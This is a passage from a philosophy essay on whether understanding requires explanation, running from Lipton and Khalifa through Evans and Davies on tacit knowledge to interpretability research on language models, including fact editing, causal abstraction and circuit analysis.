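Recognising a face and riding a bicycle do not involve answering a "why" question. Peter Lipton challenges the explanatory view more directly, because his argument concerns only understanding why. In *Understanding Without Explanation* (2009), he identifies understanding with the benefits that explanations bring rather than the explanations themselves. These benefits are four kinds of knowledge: of causes, necessity, possibility and unification (how different things fit together). If something other than an explanation can supply one of them, it can supply understanding. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa compares this to producing heat, which can be done without burning wood.

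Lipton's example of causal knowledge is a person who learns from an orrery why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but turns back for about ten weeks every 26 months. In an orrery built to scale, the Earth goes round the Sun in one year and Mars in almost two, on an orbit about one and a half times as wide. Someone turning the handle can start with the Earth directly between Mars and the Sun, and watch the line from the Earth to Mars. Twenty days later, the Earth has moved about 20° round the Sun and Mars about 10°. Both planets have gone forwards, but because the Earth has overtaken Mars on the inside, the line between them has turned about 6° backwards.

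A person can learn this by eye. She may correctly expect that Mars would never turn back if the gears took it and the Earth round in the same time, and that Jupiter, which is slower than the Earth, will turn back as Mars does. Lipton says that even if she can't describe any of this, she knows the cause and so understands. But he says she has no explanation, because an explanation has to be explicit. He says the same of a scientist who has become an expert at operating a complicated machine but can't put into words everything she has learned about its causes.

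Lipton's example of understanding a necessity is Galileo's argument that heavy bodies fall no faster than light ones. If heavy bodies did fall faster, a heavy stone might fall at a speed of eight units and a light stone at four. If the two were tied together, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall at more than eight. It can't do both, so heavy bodies must not fall faster. Lipton thinks that Galileo understood why a body's acceleration must be independent of its mass, although he made the argument without saying what causes bodies to fall.

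Newton's mechanics supplies the missing explanation. Gravity pulls on a body of mass m with a force of mg, and a force F gives that body an acceleration of F/m. The acceleration is therefore

mg / m = g

whatever the mass. A stone with twice the mass feels twice the pull, but it is also twice as hard to accelerate.

### Khalifa's reply

Khalifa grants that Lipton's cases involve some understanding, but he points out that analogies, models and deductions don't always provide it. For example, the analogy "four is to number as D is to letter" doesn't help anyone understand why four is a number. By contrast, he thinks knowing a correct explanation always gives some understanding. He also argues that whenever people understand something without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give them the same understanding and more.

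In one of Lipton's examples of possibility, Baker has agreed to lose a boxing match in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Someone who knows about the agreement but not the punch understands something about why Able won, since Able would have won anyway. It is hard to deny Khalifa's reply that a person who knows about both understands it better.

Khalifa reads Galileo's argument as a criticism of a rival explanation, that a body's mass determines how fast it falls. He holds that people who know the correct explanation must be able to rule out such rivals, or they have only made a lucky guess. So someone who knows Newton's explanation has the critical information that Galileo had, and also knows the cause. Lipton could object that this changes the subject from necessity to criticism, since a person could reject the rival after dropping stones from a tower,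 without noticing that it seemed to contradict itself.

Galileo's argument probably doesn't establish a necessity, though. Khalifa cites several philosophers whose work suggests that it shows the rival to be implausible but not impossible. Raindrops support this view, since air resistance generally does make large drops fall faster than small ones. If a fine thread joined a large drop to a small one, the small one would slow the large one down, but if the two merged, the new drop would fall slightly faster than either. These results don't contradict each other, because a tied pair of drops doesn't fall like a single drop. Galileo has to assume that a tied pair of stones does fall like a single stone. That is true in a vacuum, but it is a fact about the world that logic doesn't guarantee, so Khalifa's reply succeeds here.

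Khalifa is less convincing about the orrery. He imagines Andrew, who understands Mars's backward motion by using an orrery but can't describe it, and Belle, who can also describe it. If explanations have to be verbal, Belle has something that Andrew lacks, because she knows which words refer to which causes. Khalifa counts this as greater understanding. By that reasoning, Belle could improve her understanding of Mars by learning to say the same thing in Portuguese. Words may help her check her ideas or learn from other people, but then her understanding improves because of the checking and learning. Khalifa can easily find a better explanation by imagining that someone who can't describe what they know becomes able to, but this doesn't show that the person failed to understand without it.

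Khalifa says that Andrew may already have an explanation if explanations don't have to be verbal. He compares Fred, who is mute and explains in sign language that flipping a switch makes a device oscillate, with Dan, who has no words for the switch or the device but can flip the switch to show other people what it does. Khalifa sees no principled difference between Fred's signs and Dan's gestures. On this view, a person could understand why something happens without being able to state the reason, so Khalifa's answer to Lipton grants defenders of intuition most of what they want. *Understanding without Explanation* (Wang, 2025) defends Lipton against Khalifa and treats tacit understanding as the representative case. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call an explanation.

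A similar choice arises for unification. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists use problems they have already solved to recognise similar ones, often without being able to say how they are similar. Suppose a doctor who knows how bacteria damage cells sees that an autoimmune disease is a similar problem. Khalifa says that she may have tacitly learned a general pattern, in which something attacks the cell from outside and disrupts it, and so have a tacit explanation. If she hasn't learned the pattern, someone who had would understand the disease better. That seems right, but two doctors could make the same diagnoses when only one of them had learned the pattern, and we couldn't tell which one from the diagnoses alone.

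### Successes that are not understanding

Defenders of skill do not have to count every trained success as understanding. They can use Ryle's distinction between drill and training, which depends on whether the learner has learned to judge its own performance. Drill can teach a seal complicated circus tricks or recruits to march, but these habits need no intelligence. When the recruits learn to read maps, they also learn what counts as a mistake and how to avoid or correct it, and they can go on to improve without their teacher.

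This is a criterion for skill, and understanding why requires more. A chicken-sexer who notices that she has been careless and rechecks a chick may well satisfy it. But if she doesn't know what makes male and female chicks look different, she lacks the causal knowledge that Lipton requires. Lipton's defenders could adopt the account in Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation*, which holds that people understand a phenomenon if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what, and understand it better if the model is more accurate or comprehensive. The person with the orrery has such a model and uses it to predict what different gears would do. The chicken-sexer has very little of one, since all she can use is a link between a chick's sex and how it looks.

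The two criteria lead to different conclusions about EQUATION. Its formula captures how distance depends on time and gravity, so it does fairly well by Dellsén's standard, if a program can grasp anything at all. By Ryle's standard it is no better than the seal, because it would keep printing the wrong distance for a feather. Neural networks are harder to place. The training algorithm corrects a network from outside, which is more like the trainer correcting the seal than the recruit learning to correct himself. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, though some networks can still find and correct mistakes in their own answers. A defender of skilled intuition would therefore need to know whether a network can correct its own mistakes, or whether its answers come from a model of what depends on what. A high score on familiar cases is weak evidence of either.

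## The view that internal structure decides: tacit theories

Two solvers can give the same answers but have different internal structures. Anyone who thinks internal structure decides whether a solver understands therefore has to explain what makes it true that the solver has one structure and not the other. This is hardest when the solver can't describe its own workings.

Philosophers met this problem in the study of language. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and not "an old little lovely house", but few of them could state the rule that puts opinion before size and size before age. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that people can speak a language because they know its grammar, even though they can't put most of it into words. The philosopher W. V. Quine challenged this in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He distinguished behaviour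 that fits a rule, which the rule only has to describe correctly, from behaviour guided by a rule that the person knows and can state. Chomsky needed a case in between, where a rule guides people who can't state it, and Quine asked how anyone could identify such a case. Two different sets of rules may allow exactly the same sentences, and if a speaker can't state either set, it is unclear what could make it true that she uses one rather than the other.

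That a person's behaviour fits a rule is very little evidence that she knows the rule. A cyclist going round a bend of radius r at speed v has to lean at an angle θ from the upright, where tan θ = v²/gr. At 5 metres a second on a bend of radius 10 metres, that is about 14°. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out that such equations describe a cyclist whether or not she knows them, and raises the question of why the rules of English should not describe its speakers in the same way. A falling stone fits the formula for free fall, apart from air resistance, but nobody thinks the stone uses it.

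One could show speakers the rules and see which ones they recognise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel compared speakers to patients in psychoanalysis. A patient may come to see "from the inside" that she resents her brother, rather than just infer it from how she treats him. Nagel thought speakers often recognise a well-stated rule of grammar in this way. Stephen Stich doubted this would work for most rules, because they are abstract and technical. The test also wouldn't resolve Quine's objection if a speaker recognised both sets of rules.

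### A language of a hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), and Martin Davies developed the answer in 1987. Evans used a toy language of ten names and ten predicates. Suppose the names are German city names, such as "Wien" (Vienna) and "Köln" (Cologne), and the predicates are phrases such as "ist alt" (is old) and "ist laut" (is noisy). Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences.

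One theory of this language is a list. It has 100 axioms, the statements from which a theory starts, and each gives the meaning of a whole sentence:

- "Wien ist alt" is true if and only if Vienna is old.

The structured theory has only 20 axioms, one for each name and one for each predicate. Two of them are:

- "Wien" refers to Vienna.
- A sentence that joins a name to "ist alt" is true if and only if the city with that name is old.

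Together these imply that "Wien ist alt" is true if and only if Vienna is old. The other axioms combine in the same way, so the two theories give the same truth conditions for all 100 sentences, and both fit a speaker who understands every sentence.

Evans suggested that someone who tacitly knows the structured theory has 20 dispositions, one for each axiom. With the disposition for "Wien", she takes a sentence to be about Vienna whenever it joins "Wien" to a predicate she understands. But someone who has memorised the list does this too, at least for the ten predicates in it. Evans therefore took a disposition to involve an underlying state that causes the behaviour, not just a pattern in the behaviour. A speaker with the structured theory has one state that helps to cause her understanding of all ten "Wien" sentences, whereas a speaker with the list has ten separate states.

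### Learning, forgetting and correcting a word

The two speakers should behave differently when their knowledge of the language grows, shrinks or changes. Suppose the language gains a new name, "Genf". A speaker with the structured theory who works out from one sentence that "Genf" refers to Geneva will understand the other nine "Genf" sentences at once, while a speaker with the list will have to learn each of the nine separately.

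This test shows how a person learns, but she may later stop using the knowledge that helped her learn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such knowledge to training wheels, which come off once a child has learned to ride. For example, a pupil could use a rule to work out the ten "Genf" sentences, memorise the results and then forget the rule.

Loss is better evidence of how she understands the language now. If a small stroke destroyed the one state behind all the "Köln" sentences, she would lose those ten and keep the other 90. Damage to a list would be more likely to leave scattered gaps. The number of ways to choose 10 sentences from 100 is

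100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

Of the roughly 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten sentences, only 20 give sentences that all share a name or all share a predicate, one for each name and each predicate. If ten sentences were lost at random, the chance of such a pattern would therefore be less than one in 800 billion.

The calculation makes random loss very hard to believe, but a list can also lose its entries in groups. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophy blog post, recounts a case that Davies invented to show this. A speaker stores the memorised list in a grid of 100 memory cells, which need two kinds of nutrient to survive. Suppose the grid has a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and one nutrient flows along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to the "Köln" row fails, all ten "Köln" sentences disappear together. This happens because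 their cells share a supply, not because of what the sentences mean, so ten telephone numbers stored in the same cells would have disappeared too.

Davies answered by looking at what happens when the speaker corrects a mistake. A learner might easily think that "Genf" is Genoa, which is "Genua" in German. When a speaker with the structured theory finds out that it is Geneva, all ten "Genf" sentences change their meaning for her together. In the grid, correcting one cell leaves the other nine sentences still about Genoa. A failure of nutrients could not correct those nine cells, because the nutrients don't respond to what the cells store.

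According to the blog post, this may not settle the matter, because someone might invent a similar story about corrections. We could begin one by adding a mechanism to the grid that responds to a correction in one cell by making the matching correction all along the row. But in the entry for "Genf ist laut", it would have to replace Genoa with Geneva and keep the part about being loud, so it would need to separate what the name contributes from what the predicate contributes. The mechanism would then contain much of the structure that the list lacks, although the speaker would use it only to update her list. Similarly, someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56, and could check it by adding sevens, has a theory of multiplication but gives most of her answers from a memorized table.

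Corrections can also distinguish between theories that are much more alike than these two. The structured theory builds the rule for combining names with predicates into each of its ten predicate axioms. A theory with 21 axioms could state the rule once, as a separate axiom: a sentence is true if and only if the city has the property that the predicate stands for. This extra axiom is the 5% in the subtitle of Davies's 1987 paper, *Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?* Suppose speakers began to use these sentences as denials, so that "Wien ist alt" now meant that Vienna is not old. A speaker with 21 axioms could get all 100 sentences right by changing one axiom, but a speaker with 20 would have to change ten, and might change some before others.

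### Matching causes to principles

Davies's condition for tacit knowledge is that the pattern of causes in the solver must match the pattern of derivations in the theory. For each axiom, the solver must have a distinct state that is a common cause of all the answers the theory derives using that axiom. The "Wien" state and the "ist alt" state should therefore each contribute to ten sentences. Only "Wien ist alt" depends on both, so damage to both states should remove 19 sentences.

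EQUATION meets this condition for changes in gravity. Its value for g is a common cause of every distance it prints, so changing that value changes them all. LOOK-UP has no such common cause. Davies would call EQUATION's formula explicit rather than tacit, though, because a programmer can read it in the code.

This seems to meet Quine's challenge. Whether one state or ten underlie a speaker's "Wien" sentences is a fact about her, and damage or correction could reveal it even if she never learns to describe it. But this answer assumes that she has a definite internal structure, which is less certain for neural networks than for speakers of a toy language.

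### Can a neural network have a tacit theory?

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies considered whether neural networks could satisfy his condition. For one state to be the common cause of many answers, all the relevant inputs must share some feature that activates it. In a program that works with symbols, "coffee" is the same symbol wherever it occurs. But many networks represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the surrounding words. The patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" are similar but not identical. The inputs about coffee therefore have no feature that is exactly the same in all of them, so the answers can at best have an approximate common cause. Davies concluded that such networks don't have tacit knowledge of rules.

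Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that this requirement is too strict. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position in a space of many dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Budding thinks inputs with similar meanings only need to lie close enough for the network to process them through a shared mechanism.

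Language models are better placed than Davies's networks in one respect, because most of them start with the same embedding for "coffee" in both phrases. The patterns begin to differ only when later layers mix in information about the surrounding words. But this doesn't help with different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the most famous landmark in Paris", so Budding still needs her weaker requirement. Closeness is also easy to achieve, since even a look-up table would treat similar questions alike if it returned the stored answer to the most similar question. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether there is evidence of common causes.

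Budding draws on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. To find where the model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, they disturbed its internal activity until it no longer gave the right city, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Certain components in the middle layers mattered most. Meng and colleagues suggested that these components work as a memory that pairs keys with values. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", it produces a key, and the memory returns a value that carries information about the tower, including its location.

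They then tried to change a single fact. Suppose the memory is a grid of weights W, which returns the value Wk for the key k. To make it return a new value v* for this key, the simplest change is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, as intended. For any other key q, the value changes by (v* − Wk) multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk, which measures how much q overlaps with k. The value stays the same if there is no overlap and changes by nearly the full (v* − Wk) if q is nearly identical to k. Meng and colleagues used a refined version of this edit that reduces its effect on the other keys in the memory.

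The formula shows why an edit to one sentence can carry over to others. If "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" produce almost the same key, an edit that moves the tower to Rome for one will move it for both. The edit may also wrongly move another landmark whose key overlaps with the tower's. According to Budding, the edits generally carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. In her example, an edit moves the tower to Berlin, and the network then generates text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one answer should have left the others unchanged.

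Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits fail to carry over and some disturb unrelated facts, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places Meng's method had picked. A successful edit shows that changing a component can change the answer, but not that the answer came from that component.

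Even if the evidence were perfect, it would show less than Evans and Davies wanted. A memory of keys and values is a look-up table with a good method of matching questions to entries. It may use a single entry for the location of the Eiffel Tower however the question is worded, but that doesn't mean the entry follows from any principle. In the toy language, one state contributes to ten sentences with different meanings, not to ten wordings of the same sentence. Better evidence would come from an edit that correctly changed the answers to different questions, such as which river is nearest to the tower or what language is most spoken in the streets around it. The Brandenburg Gate answer is evidence of this kind, though the model could also have produced it just because texts about Berlin often mention the gate.

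### What a tacit theory may lack

Evans didn't think that a speaker believes the axioms of her tacit theory. He used the example of a rat that avoids a food after being sick from it. We might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but all it does with this "belief" is keep away. A person who believes it can warn her family, take small doses to build up resistance, or serve the food to an enemy, depending on what else she believes and wants. The state behind a rule of grammar is more like the rat's. It helps a speaker to talk and to understand what people say, but she can't combine it with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions.

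*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes from this isolation that a tacit theory isn't knowledge at all, because it gives the speaker no reasons and she may lack the concepts a linguist would use to state it. That may be too strict about the word "knowledge", but the argument still counts against treating a tacit theory as a full understanding of why. A speaker with a tacit theory of adjective order can put the adjectives of a new sentence in the right order, but she can't follow or give an explanation of that order, which Hills would require.

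Crispin Wright raised a different worry, that a state that contributes to all the "Wien" sentences might only be responding to the word "Wien", without representing the city. Matching causes would then show that the speaker's understanding has the same structure as a theory of meaning, but not that it is about meaning. Alexander Miller replied that a theory that has to give the right meanings for whole sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a follower of Searle would still ask how the state comes to be about Vienna.

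Another difficulty is that solvers without any theory seem to meet Davies's condition. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines a person who carries a spare heart, much like other people's, that she can experiment on. She wants to know what will happen to a man who has just climbed three flights of stairs. Without her noticing, some mechanism gives the spare heart the same exertion and records the result, and the thought that his pulse will rise to 120 comes to mind. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole class of her predictions. If the muscle became less resilient, every prediction that depended on its resilience would change and the others would not. Davies looks for this pattern, so by his condition she has a tacit theory of hearts, although she makes her predictions using a heart and has no theory of how hearts work.

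Heal accepts that conclusion if the condition is right, and adds that such a theory would have advantages. It could hardly be false if the spare heart resembled other hearts, and it is hard to see how its owner could forget part of it. She uses the case in a debate about how people predict one another. Some philosophers think people apply a theory of the mind, and others think people use their own minds as a model. If a spare heart counts as a theory of hearts, a mind used as a model of other minds counts as a theory of minds, and the two views barely differ.

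Requiring a theory to consist of something like sentences would rule out most neural networks before anyone had looked inside them, and Heal expects so many views about what counts as sentence-like that the dispute might never end. But the spare heart, like Deutsch's oracle, does seem to leave out the explanation. Its owner can find out that a stiffer muscle leads to a faster pulse, but she is no closer to knowing why than if she had felt the pulse in the man's wrist.

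### Understanding as compression

A natural response is that the spare heart is too much like the thing it predicts, since it is exactly as complicated. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that people understand something better to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. They must be able to get the information out of the representation, so shortness alone isn't enough. If two people can generate the same information, the one who uses the shorter representation understands more.

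If the toy language has n names and m predicates, a theory of it needs n × m axioms as a list, but only n + m if it is structured. With ten of each, that is 100 axioms against 20, and with a thousand of each, a million against 2,000. Exceptions reduce the saving. If three of the 100 sentences were idioms, the structured theory would need three extra axioms, making 23 in all. If every sentence were an idiom, the original 20 axioms would be useless and the list would be the shortest theory. Compression is therefore evidence about the subject as well as the solver, because only a subject with regularities can have a short theory.

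Length is hard to measure. Mathematicians define the complexity of a set of data as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, though for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount that is the same for all data. The difference matters little for very large sets of data, but it can matter for small ones. For example, a language with a one-letter command for printing the whole table of falls would make LOOK-UP shorter than EQUATION. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so a solver that has found a short one usually can't be sure it is the shortest.

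A short program may not explain anything either. On most coasts, high water comes roughly every 12 hours and 25 minutes. This rule compresses years of observations, and a sailor can use it to predict next week's tides, but it doesn't explain why there are tides. Wilkenfeld could reply that the rule doesn't generate much information, and that Newton's theory also covers the difference between spring and neap tides. The sailor would then understand tides a little, and a physicist would understand them much better.

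A flagpole is a harder case for him. Philosophers usually credit the example to Sylvain Bromberger. If the Sun stands at an angle a above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, where

s = h / tan a  and  h = s × tan a

With the Sun at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone who measures the shadow can work out the height of the pole. The formula for getting the height from the shadow is as short and accurate as the one for getting the shadow from the height. But the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the reverse. A defender of compression can reply that someone who understands the shadow has extra information, for example that a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but a lower Sun would lengthen the shadow without changing the pole. This is true, but the extra information is about what depends on what, so Woodward's test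 captures this difference and brevity adds very little.

Compression can't replace Davies's condition either. The theories with 20 and 21 axioms are almost the same length, so length gives little reason to credit a speaker with one rather than the other. And an observer can compress a cyclist's movements into an equation that plays no part in how she rides. A solver that understands by compressing must itself contain and use the compressed description, and tests of loss and correction are meant to check whether it does.

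### What each kind of solver should do

The tests so far compare a solver that uses a list with one that uses a structure, but a solver could also rely on heuristics. Someone who knows little German might assume that each German city name refers to the city whose English name looks most like it. This works for "Prag" and "Rom" but not for "Lüttich", the German name for Liège. She may do better than someone with a short list on names she has never seen, but her mistakes will depend on how the names are spelled rather than what they mean.

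The easiest way to tell explicit theories from tacit ones is to imagine a speaker forgetting part of her theory. If she forgot only what "Wien ist alt" means, either kind of structured theory would let her work it out again from "Wien" and "ist alt". If she lost the axiom for "Wien" and her theory was tacit, she would have to meet the word again in a sentence whose meaning was clear from the situation. With an explicit theory, she could combine its parts with everything else she knows. She might remember that the Danube flows through "Wien" and that the city was the home of the Habsburgs, and conclude that it must be Vienna.

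No single test is decisive, as the example of the grid with its nutrients showed for the test of loss. A solver may also use a theory for some questions and a table for others. With those caveats, the four kinds of solver should behave as follows.

| Test | Look-up table | Set of heuristics | Tacit theory | Explicit theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar parts | No answer | Right where a shortcut happens to work | Right, usually without effort | Right, though perhaps slowly |
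| A wider range of cases | No answer beyond the last entry | Errors that tend to grow with distance from the familiar cases | Right for as long as the same structure applies | Right for as long as the principles apply, and the solver may be able to say where they stop |
| A changed rule | The solver must relearn every affected entry | Many old answers persist, and the solver needs new shortcuts | A few examples correct all the answers that depend on the changed part | A statement of the new rule may be enough |
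| Clustered loss after damage | Scattered losses, unless related entries are stored together | Losses that follow the shortcuts | Answers that depend on the same principle disappear together | The same, but the solver may notice the gap and work around it |
| Rebuilding after deletion | None without the original data | Rough substitutes from other shortcuts | Single answers come back, but a lost principle needs new examples | Single answers come back, and the solver may work out a lost principle from other knowledge |
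| Stating the rule | At most, the solver recites entries | At most, the solver gives rules of thumb | The solver cannot state it | The solver can state it and apply it deliberately |

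## The view that in neural networks the difference is one of degree

Tests of loss and correction only make sense if a solver has a definite internal structure. Some critics of AI think it is a mistake to look for understanding in the structure of a neural network. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call them deflationists. On the deflationary view, a language model is just a complicated mathematical function that can be completely described in terms of multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions. This is equally true of every language model, so deflationists see no point in asking which of them understand.

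Neural networks are literally curve fitters, as Freeborn agrees, though he thinks they often do understand. He trained a small network with 697 adjustable numbers on 262,144 points from an imaginary landscape with a hill and a crater. A formula of cosines and exponentials generated the landscape, but the network contains nothing like that formula and instead approximates the slopes with many flat pieces joined at their edges. It isn't a list of the points either, since it has only one adjustable number for every 376 of them. EQUATION fits a curve too, so we can't tell from the term "curve fitter" whether a solver has a list, a patchwork or a formula.

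### Why the question comes back

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who have to decide whether to trust a model can't avoid asking what it understands. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets a surprising diagnosis. Describing the model's computation as a series of multiplications doesn't help her decide whether to trust it, because that description is equally true whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. A high score on a medical test isn't enough either, because a model can score 95% by relying on shortcuts. Nor can she simply check its record on similar patients, because which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, and that is what she is trying to find out.

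So she needs to know how the model reached its answer. She could ask whether the diagnosis would change if the disease were different, which is Woodward's test. Or she could ask whether the model also succeeds on new cases, as Hills would, or whether it has compressed many cases into one rule, as Wilkenfeld would. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has brought back the notion of understanding under another name.

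The argument is strongest for unusual cases. In ordinary ones, past results can be reason enough for trust, as they were with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. The argument also shows less than Queloz and Beckmann want. A pilot needs to know that an altimeter works by measuring air pressure, because it reads too high when the pressure is low. The pilot is asking about the internal basis of the readings, but nobody thinks the altimeter understands height. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that an altimeter responds to a single quantity, whereas a good diagnosis has to respond to many interdependent things. That seems right, but it makes the difference between the altimeter and the medical model one of degree.

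### Matching a network to an algorithm

To judge a network by its process, we have to say what it means for the network to follow one procedure rather than another. The most exact answer so far is causal abstraction, which matches a network's states to the steps of an algorithm and checks that interventions on both have matching results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The solver sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation between the shapes is the same as the relation between the faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if neither pair matches, as with a diamond and a circle shown with a smile and a frown. If only one pair matches, the answer is no.

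An obvious algorithm has two steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the shapes match and to 0 if they differ. Set B₂ in the same way for the faces.
2. Answer yes if B₁ = B₂, and no otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues show how a small hand-built network could carry this out. Suppose the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the two shapes. Two of the network's units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

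Both units output zero if the shapes match, and exactly one output is positive if they differ. The pair can serve as B₁, because h₁ equals h₂ exactly when the shapes match. Neither unit can do so alone, since each also outputs zero for some shapes that differ. Another two units do the same for the faces.

To test the match, an experimenter runs the network on two diamonds and two smiling faces, and it outputs yes. She then runs it on a diamond and a circle and records h₁ and h₂. Then she repeats the first run but replaces h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values. In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing B₁ from 1 to 0 and leaving B₂ at 1, so the output should change to no. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output after every swap of this kind. In practice, researchers report the percentage of swaps that produce matching outputs. On a yes-or-no task,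 guessing would give about 50%.

Networks that learn from examples are rarely this tidy. In one that had learned this task, Geiger and other colleagues couldn't find groups of units that played the roles of B₁ and B₂, but they did find a match after rotating the axes along which they read the network's state. With two units, rotating the axes by 45° amounts to reading the sum and difference of their outputs instead of the outputs themselves. That seems harmless, but an experimenter could also read the state in much more complicated ways, and it isn't obvious how complicated a reading to allow.

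### When every network matches every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if there is no limit on the mapping between algorithm and network and a few other mild assumptions hold. The network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit. Different inputs must put each layer in different states, and every possible output must be reachable from some state of each layer. The possible inputs must also be no more numerous than the whole numbers, which is true of texts.

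This works because, if no two inputs produce the same state, the state identifies the input. A complex enough mapping can therefore recover the input and assign the state whatever value the algorithm would have computed at that point, even if nothing in the network computes it. After a swap, the mapping can put the network into some state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The mapping does all the computation that the algorithm describes, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct. This strengthens Quine's challenge, because even interventions inside the solver don't favour one set of rules over another.

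The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can match even a network that can't. They used neural networks of various sizes as mappings. With the most elaborate one, the same-or-different algorithm agreed with a network of random weights on more than 80% of swaps. They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Tom and Ana found a coin, and Ana gave it to", where the next word should be "Tom". Their algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the name that occurs only once. With elaborate mappings, it matched the models almost perfectly before any training, when their outputs were noise. The largest model started to get these sentences right after about 3,000 steps of training, but one of the mappings had given a nearly perfect match from the start. Simple linear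 mappings, such as rotations, approached a perfect match only as that model became good at the task.

Sutter and colleagues couldn't match every algorithm to the network in practice. One algorithm for the same-or-different task copies the code for the first shape and does the rest in a single step. Its agreement with the network stayed at about 50% whichever mapping they used, and they suspect that their mappings were too small. Geiger and colleagues write as if the experiments had shown that such mappings are strikingly hard to find in general. This overstates the result, given how well the other algorithms matched.

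### Testing a match on new versions of the task

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say that every network implements every algorithm, in the thin sense that someone with the right mapping could use the algorithm to control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains what the network does. People want an explanation of a skill to cover cases they have not tested as well. Suppose a child who has succeeded with shapes and faces is given shapes and arrows. If she really compares the two relations, she should treat two arrows pointing up as she treated two smiling faces. Similarly, the network state that stood for matching faces should now stand for matching arrows. An elaborate mapping that fits the states produced by faces gives no reason to expect this.

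Sutter and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't guarantee a mapping that works on unseen inputs. But when they measured agreement on inputs they hadn't used to find the mapping, networks with random weights still did well. A strict enough test therefore needs cases of a different kind, as arrows differ from faces, and not just new cases of the same kind.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried something close to this on five tasks. In one, a language model had to say whether an item's price lay between two dollar amounts. They used linear mappings to find the states in which the model stored the results of its comparisons. Then they changed the task, for example by replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign, which made the model less accurate. For each new question, they copied the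 relevant state into runs on old questions that the model had answered correctly. If the copied state reliably produced the model's answer to the new question, they predicted that this answer was right.

Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one. On the changed tasks, their method improved on earlier ones, including using the probability the model gave its own answer, by 13.84% on average. This is good evidence that a simple mapping can help predict what happens in new cases. But they used only linear mappings, so they didn't show that elaborate ones fail. A direct test would fit both kinds of mapping to prices in dollars and compare them on prices in lira.

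Allowing only linear mappings would be a crude solution, because it might exclude real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of an activity pattern encoded the symbol, and the pattern's size encoded the symbol's place in the sequence, so a rotation can't separate the two. It seems better to keep the mappings that still hold on new versions of the task. But then whether a network "really" uses an algorithm becomes a matter of degree, since a mapping may hold when the currency changes but fail when the amounts are written out in words.

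### Many circuits for one task

Even if researchers agreed on which mappings to allow, a network might have several ways of doing the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for this in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They described the model as about 32,500 connections between its components and searched for a small set that could do the name task with the others switched off. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each picks the right name every time. They share 96 connections, 4.1% of those that appear in either. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits scored at least 91% and shared between 5% and 11%.

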